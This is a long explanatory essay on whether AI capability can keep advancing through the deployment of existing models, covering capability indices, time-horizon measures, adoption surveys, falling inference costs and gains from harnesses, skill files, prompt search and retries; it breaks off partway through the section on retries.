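# Can AI progress continue once today's models are fully deployed?

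## The claim and the terms it rests on

Chatbots and AI agents such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. To make a model, a developer runs a program that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text well, then trains it further by rewarding good answers and completed tasks. Once training ends, the numbers stay fixed and the developer puts the model into products. People keep finding uses for it long afterwards, while the developer works on a successor.

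Some people hold that AI needs no further breakthroughs to keep advancing, because putting today's models to use will produce the money, data, tools and research that lead to the next advance. As an argument, the claim has four premises:

1. Existing models are far from fully used.
2. Using them more widely yields better tools, new data, revenue and research labour.
3. These products of use are enough to bring about the next advance in what AI can do.
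4. That advance opens up new uses, and the cycle starts again.

The claim involves four channels through which the use of AI could make later AI more capable: tools, data, revenue and research labour. Even a large contribution through one of these channels may not produce the next advance. For example, a developer could earn billions from one model and spend them on a successor that is hardly better. For the cycle to continue, each new model must also open up enough new uses to support further progress. If every model opens up fewer new uses than the last, the cycle will gradually stop.

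Full deployment is the point at which wider use of existing models adds no further growth in revenue, data or know-how. A fully deployed model may still bring in the same large sum every year. Whether that revenue can fund steady progress depends on how quickly the cost of finding improvements rises.

Much also depends on what counts as a breakthrough. Derivative innovation means building new products, tools and methods on existing models without training a new base model (the general-purpose model underneath a product). New research means finding new ways to design or train models. If engineers use today's models to discover a better training method, the advance comes from both use and new research. Someone who says that AI needs no breakthroughs may mean that derivative innovation is enough, or may be making the much weaker claim that the remaining research will come easily with AI's help.

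### Invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define terms for these steps in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Invention is developing new AI methods, such as large language models, that improve what AI can do. Innovation is developing products and applications that use AI. Adoption is when a person, team or firm decides to use a technology, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was an invention. A program that drafts letters for insurers is an innovation, an insurer's purchase of it is adoption, and its spread through the industry, with the changes in jobs and rules that follow, is diffusion.

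Narayanan and Kapoor describe a feedback loop between innovation and diffusion. They expect it to take decades, as it did with electricity and computers, even if invention became arbitrarily fast. The claim that use sustains AI progress requires a further link, from diffusion back to invention or at least to better models. Their essay contains one example. As self-driving cars improved, they could drive in more realistic conditions, and developers used the better data from those drives to improve the cars again. This took more than two decades, because safety limited how far each round of driving could go beyond the last. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in hours.

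### Economic change is a separate question

At the end of 2025, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School made a remark that sounds like support for the claim. He told the school's podcast, Knowledge at Wharton, that AI development could stop that day and there would still be "10 years of disruption as we figure stuff out". Asked how generative AI differed from other new technologies, he said that quantum computing and fusion were still in the future, while a billion people were already using generative AI every week.

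Mollick's ten years refer to economic and social change. His example supposes that AI development has stopped, so capability progress, meaning growth in what the best AI systems can do, is zero throughout. The remark supports the premise that existing models are far from fully used, but has no bearing on whether using them leads to better ones. Mollick discussed capability separately in the same interview, saying that the biggest news of the year was that AI had not slowed down. He pointed to the gold-medal results of Google's and OpenAI's models at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which only about 2.5% of a group of expert forecasters had expected by 2025.

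Forecasters run into the same confusion. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate capability, deployment and the transformation of society. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both dates now look outdated, but the 69-year gap shows how far apart people can place AI's capabilities and their use in the economy.

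### What goes into a better model

A developer has three main inputs. Training compute is the computing it uses to train the model. Data are the text, code, images and practice tasks the model learns from. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so a method that needs half the compute doubles algorithmic efficiency.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, combines two of these in a simple product:

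effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a developer triples its training compute and doubles its algorithmic efficiency, effective compute rises sixfold. Either factor can grow without the other, so a company can raise effective compute by paying to train a larger model or, on a fixed budget, by finding better algorithms. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, divides the work of improving algorithmic efficiency into two inputs, labour to think of improvements and experimental compute to test them. Experimental compute is the computing that a developer spends on research runs that do not become products. Each improvement also takes more work to find than the last.

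Cotra's product has no term for data, yet data affect which skills improve. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers in those fields. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

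The channels affect different inputs. Revenue pays for training and experimental compute. Everyday use may supply data, and tools and AI research labour mostly affect algorithmic efficiency. So even if one channel works as its supporters describe, a shortage of another input can still limit progress.

### Two measures of capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. The best models soon get nearly full marks on most benchmarks, after which the scores no longer distinguish one model from another. The research group Epoch AI deals with this by placing many benchmarks and many models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

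score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, using models tested on several of the same benchmarks. This lets Epoch compare an old model with a new one even when no single benchmark is useful for both.

Points on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* are relative to a scale that gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, a value of 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, a value of 150. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra now top the index, and their predecessors, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored in the mid-160s. Values can shift when Epoch adds results and refits its statistical model. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had Fable 5.1 at 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had it at 166 in October. A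 high value also doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two leaders and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

METR's measure uses a more familiar unit, time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks in a harness, the software that gives a model tools and runs it in a loop. Finally, it fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

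A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though people often misread it as the time a model can work alone. Models usually finish much faster. The person is assumed to be a capable newcomer, who lacks the background knowledge of someone already in the job. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the odds on a particular task can differ widely. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

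By early 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for the test to measure well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few long tasks, and METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, using estimates for the others. In November METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about one human working week, doubling every 3.6 months.

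The two measures roughly agree. When Epoch launched its index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. GPT-6 Astra scores 16 points higher than GPT-5 in Lee's figures, which at that rate would give it a horizon of about 21 hours. The reported horizon of a week is about one doubling longer. However, both measures favour tasks that a computer can score, and METR's update also tried tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, although newer models came much closer than those of a year earlier.

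### What "keep going" can mean

Someone who says that AI progress will continue may mean that capability will keep rising at all, that it will rise at today's rate, or that it will rise faster and faster. Suppose that one turn of the cycle adds 10 points to a capability index, and that each later turn takes equally long and adds r times as much as the one before. If r is one half, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, so progress never stops but the total gain stays below 20 points. If r is 1, every turn adds 10 points and the pace holds. If r is above 1, progress speeds up. The four premises are compatible with any positive r, so a reader who accepts all of them still knows little about the pace.

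"Today's rate" also needs a date. Cotra estimates that from 2019 through 2025 the time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year, which is not quite fourfold growth a year. Doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year. If growth slowed from tenfold to fourfold, today's rate would end, but AI would still be improving as fast as it did when GPT-4 appeared.

Whether AI progress appears to be speeding up depends on the scale used to measure it as well as on the models. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability* (2026), argues that benchmark data may show which of two models is better without showing by how much, and so cannot show whether progress is accelerating. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and concludes that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,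 though both are tenfold rises. The doubling time looks more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for errors in the human completion times changed it by less than 10%, though a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. METR's trend is therefore decent evidence that the horizon is lengthening quickly, but weaker evidence about how much harder each doubling is.

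Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or compute. Progress can also speed up because investors supply more money or chipmakers supply more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, stresses this distinction, arguing that AI could soon automate all of AI research and the resulting feedback loop could still be too weak to speed up progress without more compute.

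### The main positions

The view that use drives progress is older than chatbots. In *AI Transformation Playbook* (2018), written for company managers, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, described a cycle in which a better product attracts users, users generate data, and the data improve the product. The present claim adds revenue, tools and research labour to this cycle.

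Others think new ideas are needed. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, proposed a different design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), built around a learned model of how the world behaves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the field was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age of research.

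Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that scaling, which means training larger models with more data and compute, is enough or nearly enough to keep AI improving. On this view, the use of deployed models matters mainly because the revenue funds further development. Narayanan and Kapoor are doubtful, and warn that what looks like the last step to general AI may turn out to be several steps.

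Cotra is among those who expect AI to do the research. She relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put recent capability progress at the company at about twice its earlier pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The assessment attributes most of the speed-up to AI, but Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Davidson accepts that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but still thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could hold progress back.

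## How much existing capability is still unused

Surveys of firms and workers provide a first test of whether existing models are far from fully used. Published estimates of the share of firms using AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten, mainly because the surveys differ in their questions and respondents.

### Who uses AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in the latest results, 25.0% had used it and 28.2% expect to be using it within six months. Use is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Larger firms also use AI more. Willison's (2026) chart of the Census data, in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, shows that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI in October, compared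 with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of firms using it understates the share of workers it could reach. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter and that those firms employed 32% of workers.

In August 2026, 16% of US employees told Gallup they used AI at work every day, 32% at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year. Some use it without any company programme. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that in a February survey of 23,717 employees, half used AI at least a few times a year, while only 41% said their organisation had integrated it.

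The highest figure comes from a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 89% of respondents' organisations regularly use AI in at least one business function. An organisation counts even if only one department uses AI regularly, and more than a third of the respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

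### How much they use it

Adoption rates don't show how heavily firms use AI, because a firm counts as a user whether one person tries a chatbot or the whole company depends on it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69% used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The hours cover only the executives' own use, and programmers or customer service agents could use AI much more.

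Profits are a rougher sign of how much AI has changed a business. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents attributed any operating profit to AI, the same share as a year earlier, although the share of organisations scaling AI across the company rose from 38% to 44%. Only 6% attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its value significant. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* similarly reports more benefit in individual tasks than in wider workplace systems. A firm may also gain from AI without being able to trace the gain in its accounts, so these profit figures are weak evidence that the tools do little.

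These surveys count users, hours and profits. None compares the tasks models can do with the tasks people give them, which would be the most direct measure of unused capability. Still, only one employee in six uses AI daily, so there is room for more use of some kind.

### How long adoption could take

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, fastest around the halfway point, and slowly again near the end. The simplest such curve, the logistic, assumes that the odds of adoption grow at a constant rate. If a share p of firms uses AI, the odds are p / (1 − p). A share of 25% means odds of 1/3 and a share of 90% means odds of 9, so the odds must grow 27-fold to get from one to the other:

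years from 25% to 90% = ln(27) / r ≈ 3.3 / r

Here r is the yearly growth rate of the odds, compounded continuously. If the odds double every year, r is about 0.69 and the climb takes about 4.8 years.

The Census figures point to a slower rate. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts them for all US businesses, from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in late September 2026. The odds rose from 0.209 to 0.326, a factor of 1.56, in 0.88 years:

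r = ln(1.56) / 0.88 ≈ 0.50

At that rate, adoption would rise from 25% to 90% in about 6.5 years, by mid-2033. An older version of the question, about AI used to produce goods and services, gives nearly the same rate. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that this share rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then widened the question and the measured share jumped to about 18%, so joining the two series would greatly overstate the speed of adoption.

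The same calculation works for employees. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives the results of Gallup's August 2025 survey of 23,068 employees. A year later, all the figures had risen.

| Measure | Earlier share | Latest share | r | Years from latest share to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses using AI (Census) | 17.3% | 24.6% | 0.50 | about 6.5 |
| Employees using AI at least a few times a year (Gallup) | 45% | 53% | 0.32 | about 6.5 |
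| Employees using AI at least a few times a week (Gallup) | 23% | 32% | 0.45 | about 6.5 |
| Employees using AI daily (Gallup) | 10% | 16% | 0.54 | about 7 |

The odds of daily use are growing faster than the odds of occasional use, so people who already use AI seem to be using it more often. But the last column assumes that everyone will eventually adopt AI. Many jobs may never require daily use, and some small firms may never need AI at all. If only 60% of businesses ever adopt it, refitting the Census figures gives an r of about 0.61, and adoption reaches 54% in about four years before leveling off. Eleven months of data fit either curve, so the forecast of 90% by 2033 is more an illustration of the method than a prediction.

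Firms' own expectations offer a partial check. In late 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed. In the first half of 2025 adoption matched firms' plans (Federal Reserve, 2026). The latest share is 2.3 percentage points above what firms predicted six months earlier. If their current forecast is too low by the same amount, the share will be about 30.5% in six months, which implies an r of 0.55.

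### Why access does not guarantee use

Almost any firm can buy access to a leading model today, but whether it can hand work over to the model depends partly on reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question belonged to a set of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right on every try and every variant, the same five averaged 86%. They scored 100% when one success among several tries was enough, so most of their failures came from inconsistency rather than inability.

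The test consists of questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, so models look worse on it than they would on ordinary easy questions. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are weaker evidence about work with text. Even so, small error rates matter when a job has many steps. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time (0.97 to the power of 20). Real errors often cluster in particular kinds of task, so a firm that knows where they occur can keep people on those tasks and automate the rest.

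A firm can also have someone check the model's work. How much time this saves depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the job. Suppose a report takes a person ten hours to write and one hour to check, and a model's draft is good enough nine times in ten. Checking every draft and rewriting the bad ones takes two hours per report on average, a saving of 80%. If checking the same model's drafts takes eight hours, because the checker has to go back to every source, the average is nine hours and the saving falls to 10%.

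Liability often forces people to check a model's work. A lawyer who files a brief or an engineer who approves a design must answer for its mistakes, no matter who or what drafted it. As long as the law or an insurer requires a qualified person to take responsibility, a model can speed up the drafting but cannot replace that person's review. A better model shortens the review only if the reviewer has reason to trust it, which usually requires a track record in the same kind of work.

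Another obstacle is tacit knowledge, which people pick up on the job and rarely write down. An experienced claims handler knows which hospitals send incomplete forms and which manager must hear about a large claim first. A model gets such knowledge only if someone writes it down or gives the model access to records that contain it. People also learn it from their own mistakes, and models have been weak at this. In July 2026 Mantell and Stewart introduced EBR-bench, a test of whether AI improves with experience in a complex board game, and reported that the models struggled.

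Finally, firms have to reorganise work around AI, much as factory owners did after electrification. If a model drafts contracts in minutes but each one still waits a week for approval, customers will hardly notice. Among the 6% of respondents McKinsey classed as "high performers", nearly three-quarters said they had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. Tara Balakrishnan, one of the survey's contributors, concludes that the limiting factor is increasingly an organisation's "ability to absorb change".

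Whether wider use can sustain progress depends partly on which of these obstacles is holding firms back. Firms can change an old workflow with time and effort, without a new model. The high performers' results suggest that much value is available this way, since their competitors can buy the same models. However, this evidence comes from 92 respondents' own accounts, and successful firms may have been better run to begin with. Poor reliability is harder for a customer to fix. Checks and retries help, but where they cost too much, the firm has to wait for a better model. Some of the capability that looks unused today will therefore come into use only after more research.

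### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Price also limits use. About one in five of McKinsey's respondents said that running costs had led their organisation to restrict its use of AI. But the price of any given level of performance is falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

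A price drop this large makes new uses worthwhile. Suppose a retailer wants a model to read a million customer messages, each about as demanding as one exam question. At 30 cents each, the job costs $300,000, which few retailers would pay to spot complaints a little sooner. At the later price, it costs $400. The lower price therefore widens deployment even if capability stays the same.

The saving is much smaller when a person has to check the result. If a worker paid $60 an hour spends two minutes on each answer, the check costs $2. The same fall in the model's price then lowers the total from $2.30 to just over $2, or by 13%. One commenter on Roodman and Bye's article expected the full cost of finished work to fall much more slowly than model prices, because it also includes retries, checking software and human approval. Another, Nils Lehr, asked to what extent prices are low because AI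 companies are selling at a loss.

Other estimates are somewhat lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of a given level of performance falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and attributes the decline to competition, better hardware and more efficient algorithms. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives roughly the same range and includes an example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini generated about 43 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, to score roughly 27%. In December, after developers had found ways to train models to reason more concisely, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months.

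The price decline is partly due to research and comes largely from new models. The science exam became cheap because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna, a later and much cheaper model. If developers had stopped training new models in January 2025, competition and better chips would still have lowered prices, but customers would have missed the savings from later training methods. Anyone arguing that today's models can spread without further research therefore can't simply assume that prices will keep falling 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye also found that the decline slows with time. The cost of achieving a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but at 4.7-fold a year two years later.

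Lower prices don't always reduce a firm's AI bill. Michael Chui of McKinsey observes that the number of tokens firms use has risen faster than the price per token has fallen, because coding agents and other demanding uses benefit most from the newest models. Firms that always want the best model don't get the full savings as older capabilities become cheaper.

### Whether full deployment ever arrives

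Developers now replace a model long before people have made full use of it. Four models set records on Epoch AI's capabilities index in about seven months: OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, o1 in December, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 about two weeks later. Since o1-mini, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year. By the time a firm has spent a year redesigning its work around one model, several better ones will be on sale. Some of the results carry over, such as well-organised records and staff who know how to check a model's output, but the new models also make possible tasks the firm had not considered.

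A simple calculation shows how rising capability keeps full deployment out of reach. Suppose that the best models gain 14 points a year on the index, and that each year firms close a third of the gap between what these models can do and what firms use them for. The gap settles at 42 points, because a third of 42 is 14. It would stay that size even if firms were adopting AI faster than any earlier technology. If they closed half of the gap each year, it would settle at 28 points. The gap disappears only if capability stops rising, and at a third a year, about a tenth of the original gap would still remain after six years. The index was not designed to measure use, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

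The first premise therefore holds, and probably will as long as research continues. But it only weakly supports the larger claim, because new models keep replenishing the unused capability. If developers stopped making new models, the surveys suggest that firms would still have several years of adoption ahead, which is broadly consistent with Mollick's ten years of disruption.

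## Getting more out of a model that no longer changes

Even if developers stopped training new models, existing ones would become more capable. A model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, are only one part of an AI system, and engineers can improve the other parts.

### The six layers of an AI system

An AI system's abilities depend on six layers:

1. Pretraining produces the base model from huge amounts of text.
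2. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent, using examples and rewards.
3. Run-time computing is the computing a model uses on each task, for instance to write out longer reasoning or to try several times.
4. The harness gives the model tools, memory and a working loop.
5. The context is everything the model reads for a task, such as instructions, documents and examples.
6. The surroundings are the databases, test programs and office procedures that the system works with.

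Only pretraining and post-training change the weights, so the other four layers can improve while the weights stay frozen. Derivative innovation is slightly broader because it also includes further post-training of an existing base model.

Most derivative innovation is trial and error. Suppose a company uses a model to handle supplier invoices, and the system pays some twice. An engineer reads the logs and sees that the model had no access to last month's payments. She adds a tool to look them up (harness) and writes down what the company counts as a duplicate (context). She has the accounts department store invoice numbers in one format (surroundings), and lets the model try again whenever a program finds a match (run-time computing). Then she reruns the system on old invoices and keeps the changes that reduced errors. Each fix works only if the model can do the job once it has what it was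 missing.

### Harnesses

A poor harness can hide much of what a model can do. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a harness built for software work and 34% with a general-purpose one. Both scores are on part of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs.

Sydney Lewis's *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) shows one way such gaps arise. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long coding session soon fills that space with old test results and file listings. Lewis set a tight limit of about 20,000 tokens and compared two versions of one harness on 169 tasks. One version gave the model the full conversation in order. The other shortened old tool results and stepped in when the model repeated itself or stalled. The first version completely solved 43 tasks and the second solved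 72. The second version also helped three other models.

Engineers who start from a good harness gain much less by changing it. Small gains are also hard to tell from chance, since the same model in the same harness can score several points higher or lower on a second run. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used harnesses, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. On 445 easier tasks, they could show that eight of twelve differences between harnesses were no bigger than 5 points.

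No harness was best for every model. OpenCode, one of the three, scored 8 to 9 points below the others with a Qwen model, and it failed to continue that model's answers when they hit a length limit. But it scored 14 points above a much simpler harness with a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks.

Continued work on a harness doesn't always help. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model on 50 repair tasks. The number solved did not rise significantly, while the later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared those two commercial harnesses with METR's own defaults and found no significant difference in time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.

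Switching models usually makes a bigger difference than switching harnesses. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each model in two harnesses. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, they found that the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), which used two models and 50 tasks, found a much smaller contrast. The table also includes Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark whose results Liu and Han cite.

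| Study | Range across harnesses, same model | Range across models, same harness |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, 54 benchmarks | about 9 points | about 45 points |
| Agents' Last Exam | 4.9 points | 16.8 points |
| Liu and Han, 45 hardest tasks | about 4 to 14 points | about 51 to 60 points |
| *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* | 2 to 8 points | 4 to 10 points |

The last column depends heavily on which models a study includes. Shi and colleagues tested small, cheap models alongside leading ones, which widens the range. Still, a better harness rarely makes up for a much weaker model. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists scores from 58.0% to 81.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, depending on the harness, and from 13.9% to 37.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's best score was about 20 points below Opus's worst.

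The 24-point range for Opus is large, but some of it may not carry over to other work, because teams tune their harnesses to this benchmark. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the 81.8% from the public code. Small leads also mean little, since 24 of 25 pairs of neighbouring entries differ by no more than noise, according to *Terminal-Bench leaderboard rankings*.

Stronger models may depend less on their harness, though the evidence is mixed. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compares models across seven harnesses. When a task counted as a success with at least 80% of the credit, stronger models' results varied less between harnesses (the correlation between strength and variation was −0.73). The pattern disappeared when success required full credit (+0.16).

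### Skill files

A skill file is a written guide to one kind of task, often with scripts and worked examples. An agent sees a short description of each file at the start and opens the full text of any that look relevant. People had published about two million skill files by the time Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SkillsBench* to measure how much the files help.

The benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, and a program scores the results. Each task comes with skill files that explain how to do that kind of work without giving the answer. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on all the tasks, with and without the files. The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, which is the source of the often-quoted 16-point gain. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports nearly the same gain on an earlier version of the benchmark, from 24.3% to 40.6%.

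Skill files raised the pass rate by 4 to 26 points, depending on the combination of model and harness. The gain was 29 points in natural science but only 12 in software and 10 in mathematics, probably because models learn less about scientific procedures in training. With skill files, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 60.8% of the tasks in Google's own harness. The best result without them was 51.5%, by GPT-5.5.

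The benchmark probably overstates the gain on everyday work, because its builders rejected candidate tasks on which the files made no measurable difference. Some files also supplied requirements that were missing from the task. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) found three such tasks. One asks for a distance in an earthquake catalogue, and the scoring program accepts only answers within 10 metres of its own. Its answer is calculated with a particular map projection, which is specified only in the skill file. A model that identifies the right earthquake but uses the ordinary distance over the Earth's surface therefore fails. Without the three tasks, the average gain in the runs that Zhang and Long analysed fell from 17.6 points to 15.3, so most of the gain did not come from supplying missing requirements.

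Skill files can also lower performance. In the earlier version, scores were lower with them on 16 of 84 tasks. Zhang and Long found no significant loss on any single task, but with three runs per condition, they could have detected only losses of about 24 points or more.

If models could write good skill files for themselves, they would become more capable through use alone. Li and colleagues had three models write their own skill files before starting each task. Pass rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no files. Some files contained mistakes stated with confidence, the models didn't read others, and writing the files took effort away from the task. The gain from skill files therefore came from human expertise. However, the models wrote these files before doing the work. An agent that finished a job and then recorded what had worked might do better, and its records could also serve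 as training data.

### Searching for better prompts

Engineers can also automate the writing of instructions. A model writes a prompt, a program scores it on sample tasks, and the model uses the results to write another. GEPA, a well-known method of this kind, rewrites prompts based on failed attempts. Another method, ACE, builds up a set of notes as the model works.

Lee and colleagues compared ACE and GEPA with their own method, Meta-Harness, which searches over the harness's code as well as its prompts. They used each method with GPT-OSS-120B, keeping its weights frozen, to classify legal cases, medical symptoms and chemical reactions. On new examples, Meta-Harness reached 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for ACE and 40.8% for putting all the labelled examples into the prompt. On the tasks used for the search, GEPA's best result was 40.2%, below the 44.2% from taking the best of many unrelated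 proposals. Meta-Harness also found a way to look up similar solved problems that raised five models' average score on olympiad-level mathematics by 4.7 points.

Meta-Harness depends on a strong model to write the code. Lee and colleagues used Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and they think the method became practical only when coding agents improved around early 2026. A new model can therefore help engineers get more out of an old one, so some derivative innovation depends on continued progress in models.

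Frozen weights also limit what a harness search can find. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) applied Meta-Harness to small Qwen models. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, changing only the harness worked as well as training the model and took far fewer trial runs. In mathematics, harness search achieved almost nothing until a little training had changed the weights. Alternating between training and harness search beat either one alone by 8 to 24 points. The models had only 2 to 4 billion parameters, and harness search alone may achieve more with larger ones.

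### Checkers and retries

A system can also get more out of a fixed model by letting it try several times and keeping a good answer. It needs a checker, such as a set of software tests or a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Suppose that each independent try succeeds with probability p, and that the checker accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. The chance of success in n tries is then:

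1 − (1 − p)^n

At 50% per try, two tries give 75% and three give 87.5%. After ten tries, success is almost certain.

But this assumes that every task is equally hard. A model that averages 50% may instead solve half of the tasks every time and never solve the rest, in which case retries add nothing. The table shows how much the assumptions matter. In the last row, the checker also accepts one wrong answer in five.

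| Success after | 1 try | 2 tries | 3 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 50% chance | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| Half the tasks always solved, half never | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% never solved, the rest solved five times in six | 50% | 58% | 60% | 60% |
| Every task has a 50% chance, faulty checker | 50% | 70% | 78% | 83% |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, derive the general result that, with a perfect checker, more sampling raises the success rate towards the share of tasks the model can solve at least occasionally. If tasks differ in difficulty, the rate rises more slowly than the simple formula implies.

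Early experiments made retries look very powerful. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reported that an open model's score on a set of software repairs rose from 15.9% with one try to 56% with 250. A repair counted as solved if any try was right.

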